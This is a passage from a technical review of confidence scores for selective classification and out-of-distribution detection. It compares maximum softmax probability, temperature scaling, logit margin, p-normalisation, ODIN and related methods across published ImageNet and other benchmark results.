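where m is the logit margin and K the number of classes. As T falls to zero, the two limits meet, so MSP ranks inputs by their margins. Liang and colleagues prove the same result for inputs without tied logits, and show that it also holds for entropy. With 1,000 classes and T = 0.1, any two inputs whose margins differ by more than 0.69 already rank by margin.

However, computing MSP at a low temperature brings back the rounding problem. At T = 0.1, 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds MSP to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 1.7, so a large share of inputs may have the same score. Using the log-odds or the margin avoids this.

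When T is large compared with the gaps, e^(−gap/T) is approximately 1 − gap/T. Adding up these terms gives

MSP ≈ (1/K)(1 + (z₁ − z̄)/T),

where z̄ is the mean of the input's logits. A very high temperature therefore ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the mean. For Kuboyama's images, this difference is 1.51 and 0.60, so the high-temperature limit puts the first image back on top. At T = 1,000 the MSPs themselves are nearly identical, at 0.3338 and 0.3335, but a ranking needs only their order.

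The low-temperature limit uses only the two largest logits, while the high-temperature limit uses all of them, and a class with no chance of being right has the same weight in their mean as the runner-up.

Liang and colleagues showed this sensitivity on their four classes of points in a plane, multiplying the logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. The classifier's predictions stayed the same, but the risk-coverage curve for MSP changed each time and moved closer to the margin's curve as the multiplier grew. They conclude that a researcher could make MSP look better or worse just by rescaling the logits, and that no scale between the two limits is the natural one.

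Their own example does have a natural scale, because a temperature of 0.15 makes the softmax probabilities exact. At that temperature, the MSPs of the two points compared earlier rise from 0.44 and 0.37 to their true chances of being right, 0.62 and 0.89, so MSP ranks them correctly. Fitting T by minimizing log-loss on enough data would find this temperature, because the expected loss is lowest when the probabilities are correct.

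A single temperature rarely makes a real network's probabilities exact, so the T with the lowest log-loss may not be the one that gives the best ranking. Finding how far apart these two temperatures are requires experiments.

### The effect on 523 classifiers

Galil and colleagues measured the AUROC of MSP for separating right from wrong predictions before and after temperature scaling. Scaling improved AUROC for most of the 523 classifiers, a result they believed was new. The worst-ranking families gained the most and closed much of the gap to the mediocre ones, but the families' ranking stayed similar.

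Temperature scaling tended to help classifiers with a fitted temperature T below 1, whose probabilities needed sharpening, and to hurt those with a fitted T above 1.

The two limits suggest why. A T below 1 moves MSP towards the margin and reduces the influence of unlikely classes. A T above 1 gives those classes more influence, which usually adds noise when judging whether the top class is right. An overconfident network needs a T above 1, so the correction that makes its probabilities more accurate can make the ranking slightly worse. This pattern is only a tendency, so the fitted T is not a reliable substitute for measuring the ranking on labelled data.

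### Fitting the temperature to the ranking

A user who only needs a ranking can choose the T that minimizes AURC instead of log-loss. Cattelan and Silva tested this on 84 public ImageNet classifiers, many of which Galil and colleagues had examined. They used ten random splits of the 50,000 validation images, each with 5,000 images for tuning and 45,000 for testing. AURC has no useful gradient with respect to T, so they tried values from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01.

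They examined two classifiers closely. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the worst AUROC in the earlier study despite its high accuracy. VGG16 is older and less accurate, but its MSP already ranked its predictions well. The table gives normalised AURC, which is 0 for an ideal ranking and 1 for a random one.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, T fitted by log-loss | 0.351 | 0.185 |
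| MSP, T fitted by AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| p-normalised maximum logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, fitting the temperature by log-loss improved MSP only about a third as much as fitting it by AURC. With the temperature fitted by AURC, MSP performed about as well as the margin, as the low-temperature limit predicts. Their scores, 0.196 and 0.194, differ by less than the variation between splits.

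When EfficientNet-V2-XL used its original MSP, its selective risk (the error rate on accepted images) never fell below 5% at any coverage, and at low coverage it rose as the threshold became stricter. The same network reached a selective risk of 2% with the p-normalised score while accepting 55.3% of the images.

None of the changes improved the confidence ranking for VGG16. The temperature fitted by log-loss made it very slightly worse, and the margin, which helped the first network so much, was clearly worse than MSP. Using the margin by default would therefore improve the ranking for some classifiers and worsen it for others.

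Across all 84 classifiers, the average reduction in normalised AURC was 0.037 from fitting T by log-loss, 0.055 from using the margin, 0.058 from fitting T by AURC and 0.069 from p-normalisation. These averages count any loss, and any gain below 0.01, as zero, so they apply to a user who has labelled data and goes back to MSP whenever nothing beats it. A user who adopts the margin without checking would get a smaller average benefit, because its losses on networks like VGG16 would count.

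A system can report probabilities at the T fitted by log-loss and use a different T, or a score that is not a probability, to decide when to abstain. Cattelan and Silva report an ECE of 13.1% for the original MSP, 3.0% with T fitted by log-loss, and 10.4% with T fitted by AURC, which gave the best ranking.

### How p-normalisation works

P-normalisation first subtracts the mean from an input's logits and then divides them by their p-norm, a measure of their overall size. If c_k is the logit of class k after subtracting the mean, the score is

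c₁ / (|c₁|^p + |c₂|^p + … + |c_K|^p)^(1/p),

where c₁ is the largest. With p = 2, the denominator is the ordinary length of the logit vector. Larger values of p put more weight on the biggest logits. As Cattelan and Silva point out, this amounts to giving each input its own temperature, since the divisor depends on the input. Doubling all of an input's logits leaves its score unchanged.

The score depends on the ratio of each logit to the top one, while MSP depends on the difference between them. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives an input centred logits of 10 for the top class, 5 for the runner-up and either 1 or −1 for each of the others. In MSP's denominator, the top class contributes 1, the runner-up 0.007 and the other 998 classes together about 0.07, ten times as much as the runner-up. In the score with p = 5, the runner-up contributes (5/10)⁵, or 0.031, and the other 998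 classes together contribute 0.010, about a third as much.

Cattelan and Silva measured the same effect in EfficientNet-B3, a smaller relative of the first network. The classes ranked 100th and below contributed 2.02 times as much to MSP's denominator as the second-ranked class. Tuning the temperature reduced this ratio to 0.005, and p-normalisation reduced it to 0.024. A very low temperature can suppress these unlikely classes, but it also removes moderately likely ones that may be informative. They attribute p-normalisation's advantage to its ability to remove the small logits without penalising the larger ones so heavily.

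Applying the p-norm score to the exponentiated logits e^z, without the centring step, gives the same ranking as MSP at T = 1/p. Raising p therefore has a similar effect to lowering T, and both methods tended to help the same classifiers.

Tuning is simple because only a few whole-number values of p need testing. On ImageNet, fewer than 500 labelled images, less than one per class, were enough to get close to the best result. Fixing p at 5 or 6 achieved almost the full average gain (0.068 compared with 0.069), although deciding whether to go back to MSP still required labels. Fixing p at 2 achieved a gain of only 0.015.

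The method also works when a user can see all of a classifier's softmax probabilities but not its logits. The logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant for each input, and subtracting their mean removes that constant.

After this tuning, the 84 classifiers' AURCs followed their accuracies almost perfectly. Some accurate networks had seemed poor choices for selective classification because their confidence scores did not separate errors well from correct predictions. Most of this weakness came from the choice of score, since the logits contained enough information to rank predictions much better.

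### Underconfidence went with poor ranking

Cattelan and Silva's results contradicted their expectation that p-normalisation would work by reducing overconfidence. They had reasoned that if training had inflated the logits in some parts of the input space, large logits might mark places where the network had overfitted and was more likely to be wrong.

They compared each classifier's gain from tuning with the share of images to which it gave an MSP above 0.999. Classifiers with many such images usually ranked their predictions well already and had little to gain. Those that gained most had fewer extreme probabilities, and the two that they examined in detail, EfficientNet-V2-XL and a Wide ResNet, were underconfident. Tuning shifted their scores upward.

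Underconfidence can harm MSP's ranking through the unlikely classes. If a network spreads a small amount of probability over hundreds of classes that are almost certainly wrong, the total can vary between inputs for reasons unrelated to whether the prediction is right. MSP falls as this total rises, but most of it doesn't affect the margin. Using the margin instead of MSP cut EfficientNet-V2-XL's normalised AURC by more than half, so most of this network's ranking problem came from the logits below the top two.

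The explanation does not apply to every underconfident network. Halving all of a network's logits makes it less confident and may change how it ranks inputs by MSP, but cannot change how it ranks them by margin. If the margins rank inputs badly, no temperature will produce a good ranking. The association across the 84 classifiers also does not establish the cause, because their training recipes differed in many ways. Cattelan and Silva suspected label smoothing and mixup, and later experiments by Xia and colleagues support label smoothing as a cause.

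Still, the networks in this collection with the most extreme probabilities tended to be the best at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. This weakens the common assumption that a network with inflated probabilities must be bad at detecting its errors.

### The claim that temperature cannot improve ranking

Temperature scaling can change how MSP ranks inputs when there are more than two classes, as Kuboyama's images show, but not when there are only two. Some papers deny that it ever affects the ranking, including Kalita and Singh (October 2026), who state in passing that it improves calibration without changing how MSP ranks inputs.

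Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, divide the gap between a real selective classifier and an ideal one into several sources of error, including ranking error. At 50% coverage, ranking error is the average probability of being correct among the half of predictions most likely to be correct, minus the average among the half the classifier accepts. They argue that calibration methods that preserve the order of the scores leave this error unchanged, and in summarising their results they count temperature scaling as one of these methods.

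Applying one strictly increasing function to the maximum softmax probability (MSP) does not change the order of predictions. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy, so it cannot reverse the order of any two predictions, but the flat parts of the curve can create ties. Histogram binning creates many more ties because it replaces every score in a range with one value.

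Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, and the new maximum softmax probability (MSP) doesn't depend on the old MSP alone, so two inputs with the same MSP can have different MSPs afterward. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge in their section on calibration that temperature can reorder inputs, and they cite the gains found by Galil and colleagues and by Cattelan and Silva, but they maintain that the effect is inherently limited.

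Liang and colleagues' two points show that changing the temperature can remove the entire ranking error. If the classifier must accept only the point with the higher MSP, at T = 1 it accepts the one with a 62% chance of being right over the one with an 89% chance, a ranking error of 0.27. At T = 0.15 it accepts the one with an 89% chance, and the ranking error is zero.

Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. It consistently improved ECE but left the gap between the actual and ideal curves largely unchanged. This agrees with the result for VGG16, and with Zhu and colleagues' finding that rescaling the logits of their trained networks hardly improved AUROC. Temperature can still help in some cases. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, a temperature fitted to the ranking cut normalised AURC by more than half. In their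 published comparison, Rabanser and Papernot used temperature to correct the probabilities and did not include a network like this one.

Adjusting a single temperature can only produce rankings between those at the low- and high-temperature limits, all computed from the same logits. If a correct and an incorrect prediction have identical logits, no temperature can separate them. Other methods can use more information. In the same experiments, averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, but took about five times as much computation as running one.

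### High temperatures for unfamiliar inputs

ODIN, the 2017 detector mentioned earlier, uses temperature scaling to detect OOD inputs rather than to make the probabilities accurate. It computes the MSP with T commonly set to 1,000, far above any value that would calibrate the probabilities.

At such a temperature, MSP ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the mean. Cattelan and Silva found that the logits of most of their 84 classifiers already averaged close to zero, and for those networks this is close to ranking by maximum logit. The earlier husky example shows why this ranking might help. The husky had logits of 12 and 11.5 for two similar breeds and 0 for the other 998 classes, while the unfamiliar object had logits of 9, 3 and 0. The husky's top logit is further above its mean, so the husky ranks as the more confident prediction.

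| T | MSP, husky | MSP, unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

At T = 2 the husky already scores higher than the unfamiliar object, and in the high-temperature limit it leads by 11.98 to 8.99. The small gap between the two breeds no longer affects the husky's score much, but the strength of its features does. Lowering T would instead favor the unfamiliar object, because its margin is 6 and the husky's is only 0.5.

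Error detection and OOD detection can benefit from opposite changes in temperature. Cattelan and Silva found that the best T for selective classification was generally between 0 and 1. The maximum logit's poor results in their table suggest that a temperature as high as ODIN's would work badly for detecting errors on familiar images.

ODIN's second component slightly alters the input. It first computes how the logarithm of MSP, at the chosen temperature, would respond to a small change in each pixel. It then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

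x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ ln MSP(x)).

ODIN adjusts the input to raise the network's confidence in the class it already predicts, whereas attackers use similar steps to lower its confidence in the right class. For a small step size ε, the score rises by roughly ε times the sum of its absolute sensitivities to each pixel, so inputs whose pixels affect the score more strongly gain more. ODIN's designers found that familiar images tended to gain more than unfamiliar ones, which widened the difference between their scores. The extra step requires one backward pass and a second forward pass.

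ODIN combines temperature scaling with small perturbations of the input. In one of its first tests, with a CIFAR-10 network and crops of Tiny-ImageNet images, it reduced FPR95 from 34.7% with plain MSP to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. These figures do not show how much the temperature contributed alone.

Both T and ε need tuning, and ODIN's designers used OOD images to choose them. Finding the settings that best separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs requires more than familiar data. A user who does not know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive has to tune on substitutes, and settings that work for one kind of image may be wrong for another. ODIN's results therefore depend on more prior knowledge than those of plain MSP, which requires no tuning.

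No finite temperature removes the unlimited growth of confidence far from the training data, since it only moves the same confidence further out.

### A fitted temperature under distribution shift

A temperature fitted on in-distribution data gives accurate probabilities only while the relation between logits and accuracy stays the same. Cattelan and Silva cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues as evidence that distribution shift can harm calibration, especially when a model has been calibrated with methods such as temperature scaling.

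With margins of 5 and an accuracy of 90%, the earlier two-class network had a fitted T of 2.3. Suppose that blur lowers its accuracy to 60% without changing the size of its margins. The scaled confidence is still 90%, 30 points too high, and correcting it would require a T of about 12. Real margins often shrink on blurred images, which would lower the confidence somewhat, but not necessarily by the right amount.

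In this case the scaled probabilities are still better than the original 99.3%. But scaling can make an underconfident network's probabilities worse if its accuracy later falls. If the network's margins are 1 and its accuracy is 90%, its original confidence is 73% and the fitted T is 0.46, which raises the confidence to 90%. If accuracy then falls to 60% and the margins stay the same, the original confidence is too high by 13 points and the scaled confidence by 30.

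Rankings can hold up better because they require only that right predictions still tend to score above wrong ones. Cattelan and Silva tuned their methods on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted versions, and ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set. They measured how many images a ResNet-50 could accept while keeping its original accuracy of 80.8%.

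| Test images | Accuracy on all images | Coverage, MSP | Coverage, T fitted by AURC | Coverage, p-normalised maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, second of five severity levels | 58.9% | 52.3% | 55.9% | 58.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |

The temperature fitted on clean images helped on the corrupted ones but made no difference on ImageNetV2, while p-normalisation helped on both. These results compare the best coverage possible with each score. Reaching that coverage would require a threshold suited to the shifted images, and a user with labels only for familiar data would not have one.

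Normalised AURC also rose under shift for every classifier, so the rankings did get worse. The increase was about what Cattelan and Silva would have expected from the drop in accuracy, since less accurate networks also ranked their predictions worse on ordinary photographs. Rabanser and Papernot likewise found that selective classifiers fell further below the ideal curve as corruption became more severe. The gap also grew on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data.

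## Comparing the scores when errors and unfamiliar inputs are mixed

A deployed classifier receives a mix of familiar inputs, altered versions of them and inputs from new classes, and one threshold has to work for all of them. Testing error detection and OOD detection separately can't show which score works best on this mix, because a score that is better at one task can be worse at the other.

### Why a better OOD score can let more errors through

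Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 familiar inputs, of which it gets 100 wrong, and 100 new-class inputs, which it always gets wrong. A perfect OOD score ranks all the new-class inputs lowest, but in this example its ranking of the familiar inputs is unrelated to whether the predictions are right. Rejecting the lowest 200 inputs then removes the 100 new-class inputs and 100 familiar ones, about 10 of which are errors. The 900 accepted predictions still include about 90 errors, a rate of about 10%. A stricter threshold doesn't lower this rate, because it removes right and wrong predictions in the same proportion.

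The lowest 200 inputs under another score might be 80 errors on familiar inputs, 60 new-class inputs and 60 correct predictions. Rejecting them leaves 900 accepted predictions, of which 60 (6.7%) are errors: 20 on familiar inputs and 40 on new-class inputs that the perfect OOD score would have caught. This system is still safer than the one using the perfect OOD score, although its score is worse at detecting new-class inputs.

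Liang and colleagues found this conflict in EVA, a large Vision Transformer that classifies 88.8% of ImageNet images correctly. They mixed ImageNet with ImageNet-O, a set of images from new classes, and compared the logit margin with ViM, an OOD score based on how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions in which familiar features vary. ViM separated the two sets far better, with an AUROC of 94.4% against 76.5% for the margin and an FPR95 of 27.9% against 81.6%. But as they made the thresholds stricter, the error rate among accepted images rose with ViM and fell with the margin.

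Rejecting inputs by their OOD score can also discard altered inputs that the classifier gets right. Liang and colleagues ran one test on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, using 8,154 test images from locations in the training data and 42,791 from other locations. A detector that rejected every image from an unfamiliar location would discard 84% of the images. Yet the AURC of the margin was 0.102 on the familiar locations alone and 0.100 on all the images, so discarding the unfamiliar locations would have gained little.

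When Jaeger and colleagues compared many methods by how well they caught the classifier's actual mistakes, plain MSP did best overall.

### Three kinds of error in one test

Liang and colleagues measure AURC on a mixture of familiar, new-class and covariate-shifted inputs, counting errors on all three together. They keep each classifier fixed, so differences in AURC come only from the confidence score.

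For ImageNet, the familiar inputs are the 50,000 validation images. The covariate-shifted inputs are the same images with 19 types of artificial corruption, at the third of five severity levels, and the new-class inputs are 17,256 natural photographs from OpenImage-O. The table gives the results for EVA, with AURC multiplied by 100 so that it is the average error rate, in percent, over all coverages. KNN scores an input by its distance to the nearest familiar examples.

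| Score | ImageNet only | With corrupted images | With new classes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2.39 | 4.77 | 11.7 | 5.43 |
| Geometric margin | 2.43 | 4.78 | 11.6 | 5.43 |
| MSP | 3.38 | 5.93 | 12.6 | 6.56 |
| Maximum logit | 4.57 | 7.64 | 14.9 | 8.33 |
| Energy score | 6.90 | 11.1 | 18.1 | 11.8 |
| KNN | 4.58 | 6.78 | 10.8 | 7.16 |
| ViM | 8.31 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 10.7 |

The two margins did best except when only new-class images were added, where KNN did better. The comparison somewhat favoured KNN, because its results depend heavily on the number of neighbours and Liang and colleagues used the number that worked best.

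The last column mostly reflects performance on corrupted images. The full mixture contains 950,000 of them, so new-class images make up only 1.7% of it, compared with 26% in the previous column. The scores could rank differently in a system that receives new-class images more often.

The gap between the margin and MSP is widest among the most confident predictions. Averaged over coverages up to 10%, the selective risk on ordinary ImageNet images was 0.16% for the margin and 3.20% for MSP. With new-class images added, these risks rose to 1.04% and 13.1%, and the energy score's risk was 27.3%. A system that accepts everything has an error rate of 34%, so the energy score's most confident predictions were hardly more reliable than average.

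Liang and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt, VOLO and ResNeXt in addition to EVA, and report that the margins again did best. The advantage disappeared on their other two tasks, classifying wildlife into 178 classes and Amazon reviews into five. The shifted data came from new locations in the wildlife task and from new reviewers in the Amazon task.

| Score | iWildCam, familiar | iWildCam, with shift | Amazon, familiar | Amazon, with shift |
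|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 10.2 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| MSP | 10.0 | 10.1 | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| Entropy | 10.6 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 13.8 |
| Maximum logit | 24.7 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 14.4 |
| Energy score | 29.9 | 34.4 | 12.8 | 14.4 |

With five classes, the log-odds of MSP can differ from the margin by at most ln 4, or 1.4, so the two scores can't differ much on the Amazon reviews. That doesn't explain the tie on iWildCam, where the limit is 5.2. Which score did better on iWildCam also depended on coverage. On the shifted mixture, MSP had lower risk up to 10% coverage (1.38% against 1.84%), but the margin had lower risk when averaged up to 50% coverage (3.21% against 3.61%).

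The maximum logit and the energy score performed poorly on iWildCam. Even on familiar locations, the average risk up to 10% coverage was 29.1% for the maximum logit, compared with 1.45% for MSP. The overall level of this network's logits was evidently a poor indicator of whether its predictions were correct.

### Whether the gap is peculiar to EVA

EVA's large gap resembles that of EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose ranking Cattelan and Silva repaired by tuning the temperature. Both networks are highly accurate but made many errors at their highest MSPs. Training with label smoothing can produce this pattern, so EVA's training recipe is a plausible cause.

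Heng and Soh also tested EVA, along with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, a CLIP model, and a text classifier for the Amazon reviews. Each shifted test combines the ordinary test set with a shifted one, and the corrupted images are at the highest severity level. The table again gives AURC times 100.

| Network | Test inputs | Logit margin | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
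| EVA | ImageNet | 2.33 | 3.32 | 4.53 | 6.82 |
| EVA | With sketches | 5.90 | 8.15 | 10.3 | 14.0 |
| EVA | With corrupted images | 5.50 | 6.41 | 7.98 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 8.61 | 9.67 | 12.7 | 16.3 |
| ResNet-50 | With sketches | 24.5 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 28.1 |
| ResNet-50 | With corrupted images | 22.4 | 22.6 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 4.83 | 9.08 | 9.08 | 14.2 |
| CLIP | With sketches | 6.84 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 20.8 |
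| Text classifier | Amazon, familiar | 12.4 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| Text classifier | Amazon, with shift | 14.1 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 14.6 |

The EVA figures on ordinary ImageNet images nearly match those of Liang and colleagues, so the gap between MSP and the margin is not due to a coding error by one group. Switching from MSP to the margin cut normalised AURC by 37% for EVA (from 0.256 to 0.161), but by only 19% for ResNet-50 (from 0.248 to 0.201). With sketches added, MSP was the better score for ResNet-50.

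Liang and colleagues trained SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output that learns when to abstain, and computed MSP and the margin from its classification output. On ImageNet with a ResNet-34, MSP and the margin performed about equally, and both beat the abstention output. On CIFAR-10, the margin matched the abstention output and MSP did worse.

The size of the margin's advantage therefore depends on the network, and the training recipe probably accounts for part of the difference. These comparisons can't show how much, because EVA also differs from the ResNets in architecture, size and pretraining data. A direct test would be to fine-tune EVA with and without label smoothing and evaluate both scores on each version.

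The gap in the table is largest for CLIP, but the cause there may be simpler. CLIP computes each logit as the dot product of the image's feature vector and a vector computed from a description of the class. These vectors normally have length 1, so the logits lie between −1 and 1. With 1,000 classes, the MSP at T = 1 could then never exceed 0.73%. The softmax would be close to its high-temperature limit, where MSP ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the mean logit.

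The results fit this explanation, since MSP and the maximum logit both have an AURC of 9.08 on ImageNet. During training, CLIP multiplies the dot products by a large number before the softmax, which has the same effect as a low temperature. The comparison therefore seems to be stronger evidence that T = 1 is a poor choice for CLIP than that the margin is better than a sensibly scaled MSP.

The same reservation applies to the other networks, though less strongly. Neither Heng and Soh nor Liang and colleagues compared the margin with an MSP whose temperature was tuned for ranking. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, that tuning removed nearly the whole gap.

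### Combining an error score with an OOD score

If one score is good at detecting familiar errors and another at detecting new classes, a combination might do both. SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis proposed in 2022, keeps the order of a softmax score on most inputs and lowers it only where a second score gives a warning. Heng and Soh use MSP as the first score and the summed absolute size of the features, S, as the second. In that version,

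SIRC = −(1 − MSP)(1 + e^(−b(S − a))),

where a is three standard deviations below the mean of S on familiar data, and b is 1 divided by the standard deviation.

For an input with average features, the last factor is 1 + e^−3, or 1.05, so SIRC ranks such inputs almost exactly as MSP does. For an input whose S is five standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 8.4. A familiar input with an MSP of 0.9 and average features scores −0.105. An unfamiliar input with an MSP of 0.95 and an S that low scores −0.42, so SIRC correctly ranks it lower. But if its MSP were 0.999, it would score −0.008 and rank above the familiar input. SIRC can't correct for extremely high confidence because it multiplies the factor by 1 − MSP, which is then close to zero.

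SIRC also keeps MSP's mistakes in ranking familiar inputs. In the EVA tests by Liang and colleagues, SIRC's AURC was almost the same as MSP's, at 3.36 on ImageNet and 6.52 on the full mixture. With only new-class images added, where the second score should have helped most, SIRC's AURC was worse than MSP's (13.7 against 12.6). SIRC had the lowest AURC of any score on iWildCam, at 9.84 and 9.94, but by a small amount.

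Heng and Soh report much worse results for SIRC, with an AURC of 16.3 on ImageNet for CLIP and 18.9 for ResNet-50. The tiny MSPs could explain the CLIP result. If MSP is always below 1%, 1 − MSP is nearly the same for every image, and the second score determines the ranking. The ResNet-50 result is harder to reconcile with the formula, because the last factor stays between 1 and 2 for any image within three standard deviations of the mean. That should not be enough to double the AURC, so the figure may come from an implementation error.

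Heng and Soh base their methods, Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN, on their result that the ideal score is the ratio between the density of correctly classified inputs and that of misclassified ones. Ordinary distance scores measure how close an input is to the training data, whereas these methods measure how much closer it is to training examples that the classifier got right than to those it got wrong. Δ-MDS summarises each group by class averages and a shared covariance, while Δ-KNN uses distances to individual neighbours. Both methods then add a multiple of the logit margin.

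For EVA, the average AURC over ImageNet and three covariate-shifted mixtures was 4.11 for the margin, 4.18 for Δ-MDS and 3.86 for the two combined. For ResNet-50, Δ-MDS alone was much worse than the margin, and adding it to the margin reduced the average only from 16.2 to 15.8. Combining scores helped CLIP more. Adding Δ-KNN to the margin reduced its average over seven datasets from 5.67 to 5.01.

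Distance helped more when the shifted images came from new classes. Averaged over four such sets, EVA's AURC was 8.20 for MSP, 6.80 for the margin, 6.60 for an ordinary distance score and 5.70 for Δ-MDS. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' new-class test, where KNN did best. Distance methods need labelled examples and their features, but they don't always need many examples. For CLIP, the combination with Δ-KNN still beat the margin when Heng and Soh used only 1% of the labelled images.

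### How close the scores are on ordinary images

The large differences so far come mostly from a few big networks. Kuboyama (September 2026) compared MSP, entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities, which is different from the logit margin, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with no shifted inputs. In the first four combinations of network and dataset, each of the three scores performed best at least once.

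The measure was AUGRC, a variant of AURC. At each coverage, it divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs rather than the number accepted, so errors at very low coverage count for less. AUGRC is 0.12 for the five example predictions used to introduce AURC.

Kuboyama mainly asked how many labels a user must read to be certain which score is best, whatever the unread labels turn out to be. With 10,000 test images, the user had to read between 68% and 91% of the labels across ten combinations. If the chosen score could be up to 0.0005 worse than the best, the range fell to between 50% and 67%. These percentages are high partly because the method requires certainty, and a user who accepts a statistical estimate would need fewer labels. Even so, the results are a reason not to choose a score from a small test when the candidates perform similarly.

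### A diagnostic system whose top score fails

The choice matters a great deal in a case from Jiang and colleagues (August 2026). Exomiser is a program that ranks candidate diseases by comparing a patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, with profiles of known diseases. Its first candidate was right 13.3% of the time for patients with ultra-rare diseases.

No threshold on the top score was usable for deciding which cases to accept. Accepting only the 10% of cases with the largest gap between the first and second candidates raised accuracy to 29.0%. Most of those suggestions were still wrong, so the gap is useful for deciding which cases to examine first, but not for trusting a diagnosis.

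If a system is right on a share p of cases and accepts a share c, its accuracy on accepted cases cannot exceed p/c with any confidence score, because it can accept no more right answers than it has. For p = 13.3% and c = 10%, p/c is above 100%, so the limit does not apply and a better score could in principle have found far more correct cases. Small language models were right on at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, so at the same coverage their accuracy on accepted cases could not exceed 46%.

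Exomiser's top score is a raw score, so it corresponds to the maximum logit rather than to MSP. Jiang and colleagues attribute the top score's failure to a level shared by the scores, which the margin cancels. To test this, they removed the shared level from the scores of another disease ranker, which they could recompute. With a fitted temperature, that ranker's top score then performed as well as its margin.

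The score level shared by all candidates still helped to show whether any of them was right. In a retrieval test where relevant documents were removed so that some questions had no right answer in the collection, the margin was the worst of three signals for detecting those questions.

### Testing a prediction by changing the input

All the logit scores can fail together if the logits are misleading. Kalita and Singh (October 2026) asked when it helps to check whether a prediction is stable under small changes to the image. They applied six mild changes, including a slight rotation, noise, blur and JPEG compression, and combined how often the predicted class stayed the same with how little its confidence changed.

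They also proved a reason to expect such a check to repeat what the margin already shows. For a change to flip the prediction, the leading logit must fall or a rival must rise by enough to close the margin. If Δ is the vector of changes in the logits, a flip therefore requires

logit margin ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

The predicted class of an image with a margin of 5 can change only if its logits move by a distance of at least 3.5. Consistency can add information only if, among images with the same clean logits, the logits move by different amounts for wrong and right predictions. Among unaltered images with similar margins, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 51.5%, close to chance. This fits the consistency score's weaker error detection on unaltered images.

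The consistency check did help in two situations where confidence was misleading. The first was CIFAR-10 images with added noise, where consistency beat the margin and helped more when MSP was more overconfident. It did not help with types of shift missing from the data used to fit the detector. The second was an attack that changed each pixel by at most 2/255. Consistency separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 83%, compared with 37% for MSP, which tended to be higher on the attacked images. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, though fewer of the attacks then succeed.

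A stable prediction can still be wrong. Kalita and Singh found that classifiers of retinal scans made many stable errors, partly because the mix of diseases differed between the training and test data.

### Where each score has done best

The logit margin has done best on large, highly accurate ImageNet classifiers used at their original temperature, especially when a user accepts only the most confident predictions. It also suits rankers whose scores can all shift together for reasons unrelated to correctness. Its advantage is smaller, and sometimes absent, on networks where the classes below the top two have little effect on MSP.

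MSP has performed as well as the logit margin or slightly better on Amazon reviews, on the mixture of photographs and sketches with ResNet-50, and on VGG16 in Cattelan and Silva's tests. The two scores performed almost equally well across Kalita and Singh's ordinary image tasks. MSP is therefore a reasonable default for a conventional classifier with few classes, but it is risky for a large public network whose training recipe the user doesn't know.

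Neither the maximum logit nor the energy score beat both MSP and the margin in any of the tests tabulated above. Their successes come from pure OOD tests, such as detecting textures, where errors on familiar inputs don't count.

Distance scores did well with EVA when many of the errors came from new classes, but poorly with ResNet-50. On ImageNet alone, KNN's AURC for ResNet-50 was 28.8, slightly worse than a random order. EVA's best score changed from the margin to KNN when the proportion of new-class inputs rose from 1.7% to 26%. A user choosing between a distance score and the margin therefore needs to compare them on the network in question, using labelled examples with roughly the proportion of new-class inputs that the system will receive.

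## Choosing a threshold and its uneven effects across groups

A confidence score becomes an accept-or-reject rule once a user picks a threshold. If the softmax probabilities were exact, Chow's rule would give the threshold from the penalty for abstaining. With a real network, the user has to estimate the error rate above each threshold from labelled examples not used in training.

### A bound for one threshold

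Suppose a threshold accepts 2,000 labelled examples and 10 of those predictions are wrong. The observed error rate is 0.5%, but the true rate may be higher if the sample was lucky. To get an upper bound, we find the error rate b at which 10 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ_{j=0}^{10} C(2000, j) b^j (1 − b)^(2000−j) = 0.05.

The solution is about 0.85%, a rate at which we would expect 17 errors among 2,000 inputs. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound. If the user fixed the threshold before looking at the labels, a bound computed this way is at least as high as the true error rate in at least 95% of samples. Even a sample of 2,000 with no errors would give a bound of 0.15%.

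### Why a search needs a correction

Users rarely know a good threshold in advance, so they try many and keep the one that accepts the most inputs within the target error rate. This favours thresholds where the sample happened to contain few errors. The upper bound on each threshold's error rate has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with k thresholds the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as k times 5%.

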